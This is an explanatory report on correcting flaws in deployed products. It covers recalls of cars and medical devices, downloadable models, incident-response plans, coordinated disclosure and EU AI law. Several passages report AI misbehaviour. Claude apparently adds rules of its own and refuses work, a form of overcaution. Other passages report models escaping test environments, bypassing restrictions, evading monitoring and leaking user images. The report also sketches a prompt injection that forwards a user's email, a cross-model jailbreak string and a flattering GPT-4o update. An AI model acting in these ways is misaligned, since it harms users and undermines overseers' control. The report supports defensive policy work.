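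However, Anthropic's denial is not proof. In the spring, the company at first seemed to dismiss complaints about Claude Code that it later traced to three real faults. In June, it hid a restriction on AI research, which makes a second one easier to suspect. Arbus blamed part of the alarm on screenshots of the outdated June system card, but those screenshots might have convinced fewer people if Anthropic had never adopted the policy.

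The limit that Anthropic did announce could also affect skills it wasn't meant to restrict. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) quotes a user who asked how the company could call alignment unsolved and still claim to restrict a few skills without damaging others. Repairs in PatchBench had side effects, which supports the general worry. Anthropic says it made sure that the training changes didn't affect agentic coding or traditional machine learning research. Showing otherwise would require tests of Fable 5.2 itself.

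A training limit is also harder to disclose than a classifier. The product can show a notice when a classifier acts on a request, but nothing triggers a notice when an answer is affected by a skill the model never fully learned. Anthropic told customers about the limit in the launch announcement, yet someone who gets a poor answer about a training run still can't tell whether the limit was responsible.

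### Finding the cause from outside

Reporters can establish what a model answered, when users saw it and how the company responded. They can also test whether a fix works, as Reuters did with Grok. To find out why the model gave the answer, they usually need instructions, logs or weights that only the developer has.

Critics learned about the June restriction by reading the system card, not by noticing weaker answers. If Anthropic had left it out of the card, critics might never have discovered the cause of any weaker answers. The hourly one-letter checks for silent changes would probably have missed the restriction too, because it affected only requests on certain topics. Disclosing it brought criticism that complete silence might have avoided, which gives companies a bad incentive to hide such restrictions.

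For the November complaints, the possible causes would leave different traces.

| Possible cause | What outsiders could expect to see |
|---|---|
| A hidden restriction during use | Worse answers on flagged topics, with better answers to equivalent requests that avoid the trigger |
| The announced training limit | Weakness in kernels and language model design, at about the level of Opus 5.5, however the user words the request |
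| Overcaution | Trouble in long tasks on any subject, including with Opus 5.5, and a rule in the log that Claude made for itself |
| Ordinary mistakes | Similar failures by competing models on the same task |

Kozloski's complaint fits overcaution better than a restriction on AI research, since it came from a dating product and involved a rule that Claude seems to have made for itself. Breunig suggests that complaints about regulated subjects, such as privacy and copyright, may instead arise because Claude falls back on its training when the user's instructions don't fully specify what to do. Schirano's complaint could fit any row of the table. Breunig also cites a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 does worse than the Chinese model GLM-5.3, but that result is expected given the announced limit, so it isn't evidence of a secret one.

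A proper test would run Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and a competing model many times each with the same starting files and instructions, and the judges wouldn't know which model did the work. It would also include tasks of similar difficulty outside AI research. If Fable 5.2 completed 50% of the AI tasks and Opus 5.5 completed 70%, the testers would need about 90 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Long training runs are expensive, which helps explain why people post one or two striking examples instead.

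According to KIberblick, nobody had published an independent investigation by November 28. Arbus asked affected users to send Anthropic their session IDs, which Claude Code displays when they type "/status". Anthropic can use the IDs to look for the self-made rules it suspects, but nobody else can check its findings unless the users also publish their complete logs.

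## Recalls: cars, medical devices and downloadable models

Anthropic can look into a complaint about Claude and keep the findings to itself, but a US car manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which publishes the report. The report covers how many vehicles have the fault, what the fault does, when the manufacturer learned of it and how the manufacturer will fix it.

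A recall is a formal action to correct or remove a product already in use. A recalled car doesn't always go back to a garage, because the remedy can be a software update that it downloads overnight. Unlike an ordinary update, a recall leaves a legal record. The manufacturer must provide the remedy free and usually has to report each quarter how many vehicles have received it. NHTSA can later investigate whether the remedy worked.

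### Tesla's update for two million cars

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

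Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), filed that December, covers 2,031,220 vehicles, some of them built in 2012. The report describes the defect as controls that may not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla didn't agree with NHTSA's analysis but accepted a recall to end the investigation, which had lasted nearly 28 months. It planned to start sending out a software update a week after that decision.

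The update spread quickly. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 1,821,966 vehicles (90%) had it in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,007,492 (99%) had it by the end of 2025, leaving about 23,700 without it. Physical repairs can take longer. Tesla also recalled 137 cars whose steering wheels could come off, and its *Recall Annual Report 23V385* (2026) shows that it had dealt with 105 of them after about two years and all 137 a year later. That recall is too small to support much of a comparison.

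These figures count the cars that received the update but don't measure whether it made them safer. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that question on April 25, 2024. It explained its reasons in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) and gave more detail in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). It had counted 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. When its testers covered the driver-facing camera, they could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

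One part of the remedy was also optional. If a driver turned the wheel by accident, Autopilot could stop steering but keep controlling the speed, and the driver might not notice. Tesla added a setting that switches off steering and speed control together, so that the car slows down more noticeably. The setting was off by default on cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla's completion figures presumably count these cars as remedied whether or not drivers turned the setting on.

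Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had attempted "the least possible remedy". The letter supports his criticism of the remedy's design, but it is weaker evidence that the remedy failed on the road, because the same cars might have had more or fewer than twenty crashes without the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy so that it could compare crash rates.

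Other software fixes have satisfied the regulator. In October 2023 Tesla began sending out an update for a fault that could disable power steering, and in February 2025 it filed a recall. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026 because complaints had clearly fallen after the update, according to the Chinese news site 界面新闻 (Jiemian) in *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026). In April 2026 NHTSA had also closed an inquiry into a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla by remote control. It had found only low-speed incidents and judged Tesla's updates sufficient, according to Goytia (2026) in *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*.

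### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns all the vehicles it has recalled, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone else to install an update. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how an earlier update caused its cars to start driving past stopped school buses.

A software release dated August 20, 2025 added a component that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. This component interacted with an existing feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

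Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and on October 30 the company decided not to wait for its next scheduled release. It installed the fix in stages from November 5 to November 17, finishing eight weeks after the first case. By then it had received 12 citations for the behavior, though there had been no collisions. Every car had the new software when Waymo filed the recall on December 10, so the filing just put the fault on record.

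Waymo cars continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, covers a case in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The car stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November update may have worked as Waymo intended, because the mistake came from a person the software relied on.

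On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo's recall remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools counted 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and that Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026. Later changes may have worked where the recall remedy didn't, but a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

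### Restricting the cars until a fix is ready

Waymo has filed at least five other recalls since May 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes one over collisions with gates and chains.

| Fault | Vehicles | What Waymo did | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 | Installed new software from November 7 to December 26, 2024 | May 12, 2025 |
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Installed new software from November 5 to 17, 2025 | December 10, 2025 |
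| Driving onto flooded roads | 3,791 | Tightened weather limits and updated maps by April 20, 2026 | May 6, 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Stopped freeway driving on May 19, 2026; began installing new software on June 16 | June 12, 2026 |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Stopped freeway driving in November 2026; still working on a remedy | November 19, 2026 |
| Responding badly to police directing traffic | 4,488 | Finished installing new software on November 6, 2026 | November 19, 2026 |

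In three of the six cases, Waymo filed the recall after it had corrected every car. In the case of the gates and chains, it filed more than four months later and wrote that it was doing so to meet its reporting obligations. Anyone who relied on recall notices would have learned of these three faults only after the risk had fallen.

Waymo first responded to problems with floods and freeways by restricting where or when its cars could drive. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) reports that an empty robotaxi encountered a flooded road on April 20, 2026. On higher-speed roads, the cars could detect the water and slow down but not stop, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By the end of that day, all the affected cars had the tighter weather limits described in NHTSA's letter. This was much faster than training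 the software to assess floodwater, though passengers presumably lost some rides in bad weather.

In mid-April, Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and the company restricted freeway driving in that city only. On May 18, seven of its cars drove into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the next day it stopped freeway driving everywhere, according to American Bazaar (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A new version began reaching the cars on June 16, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

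After Waymo's cars returned to freeways, they had 11 more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9. None caused a collision or an injury, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driving an imminent hazard and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The June fix may have been too narrow, a risk Chang, Shen and colleagues warned of when they criticized fixing one failure at a time. But according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo attributes the later incidents to unusual circumstances, so they may have had a different cause.

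### Cruise: the missing part of the crash report

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, got into more trouble over what it told regulators than over the fault in its software. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the type of collision and moved the car toward the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

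Cruise's first written report to NHTSA described the impact but left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24 and said Cruise had at first shown it only part of the video. Cruise disputed this. Later, a law firm that Cruise had hired found that employees had tried to play the full video for regulators over a poor internet connection and had not themselves pointed out the dragging.

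The fault itself was simple to fix. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash. The company estimated that without the change such a collision might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, a distance that a large fleet would eventually drive.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the omission, which had left its crash reports incomplete. In November it admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The following month General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost and growing competition. An AI developer could easily leave a similar gap in its first account of an incident, since it often has to answer questions before it understands the cause. It can say that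 the account is incomplete, but it should include the worst thing it already knows.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also counts many software corrections as recalls. In JAMA Health Forum, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had authorized up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors (109 recalls) and delayed or lost functions (44).

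About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Lee and colleagues also found that recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation, which tests how well a device works on patients or their data. This fits the idea that testing before release would have caught some of the faults. But the share of early recalls is inflated because many of the devices were new, and a device authorized in 2023 had no time to have a late recall. A recall may also have nothing to do with the device's AI, as when a scanner with an AI feature has an electrical fault.

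### Approving changes in advance

A company that wants to change the AI model in a medical device after release may need a new FDA review, which delays repairs as well as risky changes. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, the methods it will use to make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If an update follows the plan, the company can release it without applying again.

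A hypothetical program examines brain scans and moves those with signs of bleeding to the top of a radiologist's list. The authorized version finds 92% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. Under the plan, the company can retrain it on images from more brands of scanner. Each new version is tested on 1,000 scans kept out of training, 400 of which show a bleed. To pass, it must do at least as well as the old version overall and find at least 88% of the bleeds in each brand's scans.

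The first retrained version finds 380 of the 400 bleeds (95%) and flags 9% of the healthy scans. But on one brand of scanner it finds only 34 of 40 bleeds (85%), so the company can't release it even though its overall score has improved. The company adds more images from that brand and retrains, and the next version finds 37 of the 40 and passes. The company releases it to a few hospitals first, informs users of the change and keeps a record. If the company later wanted the program to detect strokes caused by a clot, it would need a new authorization, because that is a different medical use.

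In this example, with only 40 bleeds from a brand, a version with a true detection rate of 92% would still fail the 88% requirement about one time in five. A poor version could also pass by luck, especially if the company kept retraining it and repeating the test on the same scans. A good plan therefore needs enough cases in each group and a limit on repeated attempts. It could also cap negative flips, which are bleeds that the old version found but the new one misses.

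### A model that nobody can call back

Tesla and Waymo can send an update to all or nearly all of their cars, but the publisher of a downloadable model can't update every copy. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway released in October 2022, is a clear example. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of images on the web. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside organizations confirmed more than 1,000 of them.

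LAION, the nonprofit behind the list, took it offline and in August 2024 published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. Developers could train new models on the cleaned list, but models already trained on the old one did not change. The Stanford report recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. In August 2024, nearly two years after the model's release, Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, without a public explanation. Another account there continued to offer a copy.

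A replacement had existed since November 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on data filtered more strictly to remove sexual images. Many users stayed with version 1.5 because they preferred its pictures. A Tesla owner has little reason to refuse a safety update, but some people keep an old image model because it produces images that the new one doesn't. An optional fix is therefore least likely to reach the people who would misuse the flaw.

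Derived models make the problem larger. People fine-tune a published model, merge it with others or train small adapters for it, then share the results under new names. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found long chains of derived models. Licenses tended to become less restrictive along the chain, often in violation of the original terms. They didn't measure how repairs spread, but if legal conditions get lost along the way, safety warnings could too. Repairing the original model doesn't change the models derived from it. The developer of each derived model would have to notice the repair, start again from the corrected weights and repeat the fine-tuning. Hugging Face's download counts don't show how many people have done this or how many old copies are still running.

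In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned about a similar difficulty with Chinese models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), their report argues that American companies are building these models into so many products that removing them later would take years. It names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and recommends barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That timescale is plausible for a whole economy, since someone would first have to find every copy and derived model, but one company with a good set of tests could replace the model in its own product much faster.

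### The case for having your own copy

The publisher's lack of control over downloaded copies also protects users. A company that runs its own copy can keep one version for as long as it likes, while an API customer has to move when the developer retires a model. Nobody else can change the copy without telling the company, as a hosting provider could.

Users can also repair a model when its maker does not want to. The R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, avoided questions that are politically sensitive in China. The next month the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version that answered them. Access to the weights also lets outsiders inspect a model and test repairs, as in PatchBench.

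These are advantages for an organization with engineers who can use them. A small business that downloads a model and leaves it running has nobody to repair it and may never hear of the flaw. Users who can retrain a model can also remove its safeguards. Open weights can be the safer choice when a flaw mainly harms the user's own product, because the user has the means and a reason to fix it. For a flaw that lets users harm other people, such as the one in Stable Diffusion 1.5, it is much safer if the developer can correct every copy.

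### What carries over to general-purpose models

A model that runs only on its developer's servers resembles a Waymo fleet, since the developer can change every copy. The developer could even withdraw a flawed snapshot from customers who had pinned their products to it. Reaching every copy is therefore easier than it is for Tesla, and the harder problems are recognizing a defect and confirming that the repair worked.

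Flaws in cars are easier to notice than flaws in chatbots because other people can see what cars do. School buses carry cameras, police write citations and companies must report certain crashes. A chatbot's bad medical advice usually appears on one person's screen, and that person may not know it is bad. Counts of chatbot incidents will therefore miss far more than counts of traffic violations, and general AI laws that require incident reports can't make developers report harm they never learn about.

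The standard is also clearer for cars. In Texas a driver must stop for a school bus with its signals on, so a car that drives past has failed. A medical device has a stated use, and its maker can build a test around it. A general-purpose model has no single use, so no test could support approving all its future changes in advance. A change control plan makes more sense for a particular product, such as a program that summarizes patients' records. But if the program runs on another company's model, its maker needs the current snapshot of that model to stay available until it has tested the next one. The 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises could be too short for that testing.

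Waymo's restrictions are also harder to copy in a chatbot. The company's software can tell a freeway from a city street with near certainty, but a chatbot's filter can't recognize a forbidden subject as reliably. Restrictions like these work best on a feature with clear limits, such as generating pictures of people.

The inquiry into Tesla's remedy would be easier to adapt. NHTSA asked how often the system was in use each week, with and without the fix, so it could calculate a failure rate. An AI developer could publish the equivalent for a serious flaw: the number of requests before and after the repair, the share of a random sample that showed the flaw, and the number of requests still going to versions without the fix. Developers already have the request counts, and they would need the sample anyway to check whether the repair worked.

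## Response plans, flaw reports and legal duties

NHTSA could ask Tesla for mileage figures because US law already set out what a carmaker must do about a safety defect. Developers of general-purpose AI models have had less to follow. Researchers and companies have published plans for responding to flaws, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some kinds of report. Much of the advice comes from experience with cyberattacks. It is reasonable, but no study seems to have examined whether developers that follow it repair flaws faster or with less harm.

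### From limiting one user to a full shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer could respond when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. The paper was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and is mainly about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. Most of its plan would also work for smaller flaws, but only in models that the developer still controls. It groups the possible restrictions into five kinds.

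| What the developer restricts | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users | Blocking people who misuse the model, or keeping it available only to an approved list |
| Amount of use | Capping the number of prompts per hour or the number of apps built on the model |
| Abilities and features | Filtering answers, shortening the text the model can take in, or stopping it from setting its own subgoals |
| Kinds of use | Forbidding high-stakes applications, or cutting off web browsing and other tools |
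| All use | Withdrawing the model, cutting power to its servers, deleting it, or barring its return until an independent review |

The right response depends on where the harm comes from. Blocking accounts can stop a few abusers, but it doesn't help when ordinary users trigger a flaw by accident. A cap on prompts reduces the number of harmful answers but not the share that are harmful, so it gives the company more time but also limits everyone's harmless requests. A list of approved customers lets a hospital keep a service that others lose. But in one of the paper's hypothetical cases, the company cuts off even its approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts.

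O'Brien and colleagues also want companies to decide in advance who may order a restriction. In another hypothetical case, software shuts out most customers after users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The head of the security team, acting alone, orders a full shutdown at five in the morning while the chief executive is asleep. Toyota similarly lets any factory worker stop the production line by pulling a cord. Since false alarms are expensive, the paper recommends a low threshold for mild measures, such as a filter, and a high one for a shutdown.

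Shutting a model down becomes harder as more products depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, but few products relied on either. A developer that withdraws a model used by thousands of business customers could break their products, lose those customers to a competitor and violate contracts that promise reliable service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contracts that allow emergency restrictions, and backup systems for customers whose work affects people's safety. They also mention a shared insurance fund, like those shipowners use, to cover part of the loss when a company has to withdraw a model.

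### One flaw, step by step

The plan has four stages: preparing, monitoring and analyzing, executing, and recovering. Suppose a developer releases a new version of its model, which runs in the developer's own app and in thousands of other products, including software for clinics. When parents ask about liquid medicine for a child, the model sometimes misplaces a decimal point and recommends ten times the correct dose.

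Months earlier, the developer listed dangerous medical advice as a possible failure and decided to act if it received two credible reports of a dangerous dose on the same day. On every shift, one person can restrict medical answers without asking an executive. The developer also keeps emergency contacts for its healthcare customers and has agreed with each customer on what its product will use if the model becomes unavailable.

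At 9:00 on Tuesday, a pharmacist reports a bad answer in the app. At 11:00, a company that makes software for clinics reports another. Staff ask the new version about children's doses 200 times, in different wordings, and get 12 dangerous answers, while the old version gives none in 200 attempts. Staff declare an incident at noon, although nobody knows the cause yet.

By 12:30 the app is sending questions about children's medicine to the old version. This doesn't protect people who use other products, so staff phone the clinic software companies and ask them to switch to the old snapshot or their backup. They then email the remaining API customers and the cloud resellers. At 2:00 the developer publicly warns parents not to rely on the model for doses and to check any they have received since Monday. It also contacts health authorities, which can warn doctors, and other AI developers, whose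 models might make the same mistake.

On Wednesday, staff try related questions and find the same error in doses for pets, so they extend the restriction. They also search earlier conversations, as far as their privacy rules allow, for people who were told a wrong dose. They message those people because rolling back the model can't withdraw an answer that a parent has already read.

Recovery takes several weeks. Engineers trace the error to a batch of training data, retrain the model and test it with questions about children's doses worded in many ways. They also check that it still answers harmless questions about medicine. The developer releases the corrected version in stages and publishes a post-mortem. It also investigates why its tests missed the error and adds the missing cases to them.

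This response works quickly because two people recognized a bad answer and reported it to the developer on the second day. If parents had trusted the doses, the plan could have gone unused for weeks.

### What companies plan and what they have tried

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends that a company contain the harm in the first hour by blocking inputs known to cause it, turning on filters or restricting access. Within 24 hours, the company should extend those measures to related cases. It should then fix the source over the following days or weeks. After each stage, staff should keep watching for a set period, because one successful test is weak evidence that the measures worked.

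The guidance also recommends that companies judge severity by context, since a wrong answer about medicine matters more than one about trivia. It advises deciding in advance which records to keep, because investigators need detailed logs but privacy rules often restrict them. It also recommends rotating staff who have to read disturbing material and rehearsing at least one AI incident a year.

Microsoft doesn't report how well this works. The one-hour target also leaves out any time before the company declares an incident. With the GPT-4o update and Claude Code's lower reasoning effort, much of the delay came before each company accepted that it had a problem. A company could meet the target every time and still leave users exposed for weeks. The time from the first harmful answer to the first restriction would be a better measure, though a company can usually calculate it only afterward.

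In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, collected what developers had disclosed about their response plans. OpenAI told the institute that it could quickly roll back a model worldwide or restrict features such as tool use, and that it had on-call staff and thresholds for escalating an incident. The Chinese developer Z.ai gave more detail, reporting that it could roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It said it had also held a live drill, named an incident commander and kept people on duty around the clock.

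The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though the companies may have had internal ones. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they identify and respond to the most serious incidents.

OpenAI offered the GPT-4o rollback as evidence that its procedure works, although the restored version was also too flattering. A drill can show that a company is able to switch versions quickly, but someone still has to check whether the older version is safe.

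### Reporting a flaw from outside

In software security, a person who finds a weakness usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the details, a practice called coordinated disclosure. In 2025 Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other researchers proposed adapting it to AI. They wanted a standard form for reports, a shared system for passing each report to everyone affected, and programs at each developer that accept reports of all kinds of flaws and protect researchers who act in good faith from legal action.

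Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a form in *FLARE-AI*, after comparing 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases. The number of questions ranged from seven to 53, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know some of the systems existed, and those who did often couldn't tell which flaws each would accept. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three of them in its program for security flaws.

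Suppose a researcher finds a string of odd characters that makes models from four companies comply with requests they would normally refuse. Each company has to repair its own model, so the researcher has to find four reporting channels and fill in four different forms. If only one company hears about the problem, the other three models stay vulnerable. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same weakness could plausibly affect the competitors' models.

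A flaw in one model may also need several reports, because the model's developer, a cloud reseller and a downstream developer each control different parts of the product. To find the cause, the model's developer needs to know the version, the mode and whether the user reached the model through an app, the API or another company's product. Most report forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. In August 2025, knowing how users reached the model could have helped Anthropic notice that misdirected requests were much more common on its own platform than on Amazon Bedrock.

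A person filling in the FLARE-AI form first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the earlier answers determine which questions follow. Six questions are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. The person can then download the report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once, in a format their software can read.

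Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers also tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led to changes. This is good evidence that the form addresses real frustrations. It is unknown whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and the paper leaves that to future work. It also warns that a central channel for reporting unrepaired weaknesses could attract attackers, although FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing the reports itself.

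### When to warn the public

Publishing a flaw early lets users protect themselves but can also teach attackers how to exploit it. Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page can make an AI assistant forward a user's email to a stranger. Ten attackers know about the flaw, each exploits it against 20 users a day, and a repair will take 14 days. If nobody publishes the flaw, 2,800 people will be affected before it is repaired.

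If a researcher publishes the full method, half the users might turn off web browsing, but the number of attackers might rise to 100. The attacks would then affect 14,000 people. If the researcher instead warns people to turn off browsing without explaining the method, and the number of attackers stays at ten, the attacks would affect 1,400 people. These numbers are invented, and a warning often gives skilled attackers a useful hint, but the example shows that a developer can often warn users before it is safe to publish every detail.

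The decision is easier when a model gives a wrong medicine dose. The developer should warn people at once, because the warning doesn't help an attacker and parents are at risk until they hear it. Disclosing a method for getting weapons instructions out of a model could help attackers. Ordinary users can't protect themselves by knowing about the method, so a short delay does them little harm.

A delay in publishing a flaw needs a limit, or the developer could postpone the repair indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles reports of software flaws, normally publishes a flaw after 45 days even if there is no fix. That limit may be too long when a developer can restrict the model the same day, and too short when only retraining can remove the flaw. Developers also need to know whether the person reporting a flaw has already published it or is about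 to. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only CERT's and Google's include this question.

### Tens of thousands of incidents to sort

Someone has to decide which reports matter. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article published on September 26, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider a problem. The models had bypassed restrictions, escaped from closed test environments, hijacked websites or tried to avoid monitoring.

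The count comes from anonymous sources and includes events from both real use and internal tests, some of which were designed to provoke bad behavior. It covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most of the events were not known to have caused real-world harm. It therefore measures how much the companies have to investigate, but is a poor guide to how often customers are at risk.

Mills reports that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small share of bad results produces thousands of cases. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but that rate can't be applied to ordinary use because Anthropic had designed the tasks so that the model could not complete them without escaping.

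Suppose a company has 30,000 incidents to review and a first look at each takes ten minutes. That is 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person. If 2% then need a two-day investigation, that adds 1,200 working days. AI can do some of the sorting, but people would still have to check a sample of the cases it dismissed.

The order in which a company reviews cases matters more than the total number. It should first look for cases that affected someone outside the company, then for those that could still happen in a released product. By that standard, the 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents leaked online should be reviewed before a thousand failed escapes in a test. Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's review had gone more slowly than the company wanted. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, which stopped one source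 of new cases while staff worked through the old ones.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the broadest of the new laws, but its strictest duties, which cover "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, are not yet in force. A company that has reason to think a high-risk system it provides breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the businesses that distribute or use it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

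Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report within 15 days of learning of an incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or amounts to a widespread violation. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

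This reporting duty has formally applied since August 2, 2026, the general starting date in the EU AI Act's *Article 113*. But the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so companies probably have little to report under the duty until December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) doesn't resolve this gap because it predates the postponement.

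Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could make the cause harder to establish. This need not delay an urgent fix, since the provider can notify them and save a copy of the old model, prompts and settings first. The rule is sensible for AI products because evidence can disappear as soon as engineers change something.

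If a flaw in a general-purpose model harms people through a hiring product, the company that provides the product has to report it, but only the model's developer may be able to find the cause. Companies that build products on other developers' models therefore need contracts that require those developers to help them investigate.

Separate duties already apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Act classifies as having "systemic risk". These developers must report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to fine these developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

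The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily, sets more precise deadlines. Signatories must send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, they must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must cover the root cause and the corrections. These reports contain much more than most developers publish voluntarily, but the public may never see them.

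### New EU rules on intimate images and enforcement

The 2026 amendment also responds to the kind of abuse that Grok made easy. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not offer AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union expects providers to correct misuse they observe or others report, including ways around their safeguards.

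For Grok, a limit like the one X introduced on January 14 would probably not be enough if journalists could still get around it weeks later. The rule takes account of how a company distributes its system, so the publisher of a downloadable model doesn't have to do the impossible, such as correcting every copy.

The amendment gives the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for products built by the same company or group as the underlying model. This appears to include ChatGPT and the Claude apps. The Office can order a company to fix a violation by a deadline and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily revenue until it does. Products that other companies build on the same model generally remain under national authorities. A single flaw could therefore lead to separate investigations by the AI Office and several countries.

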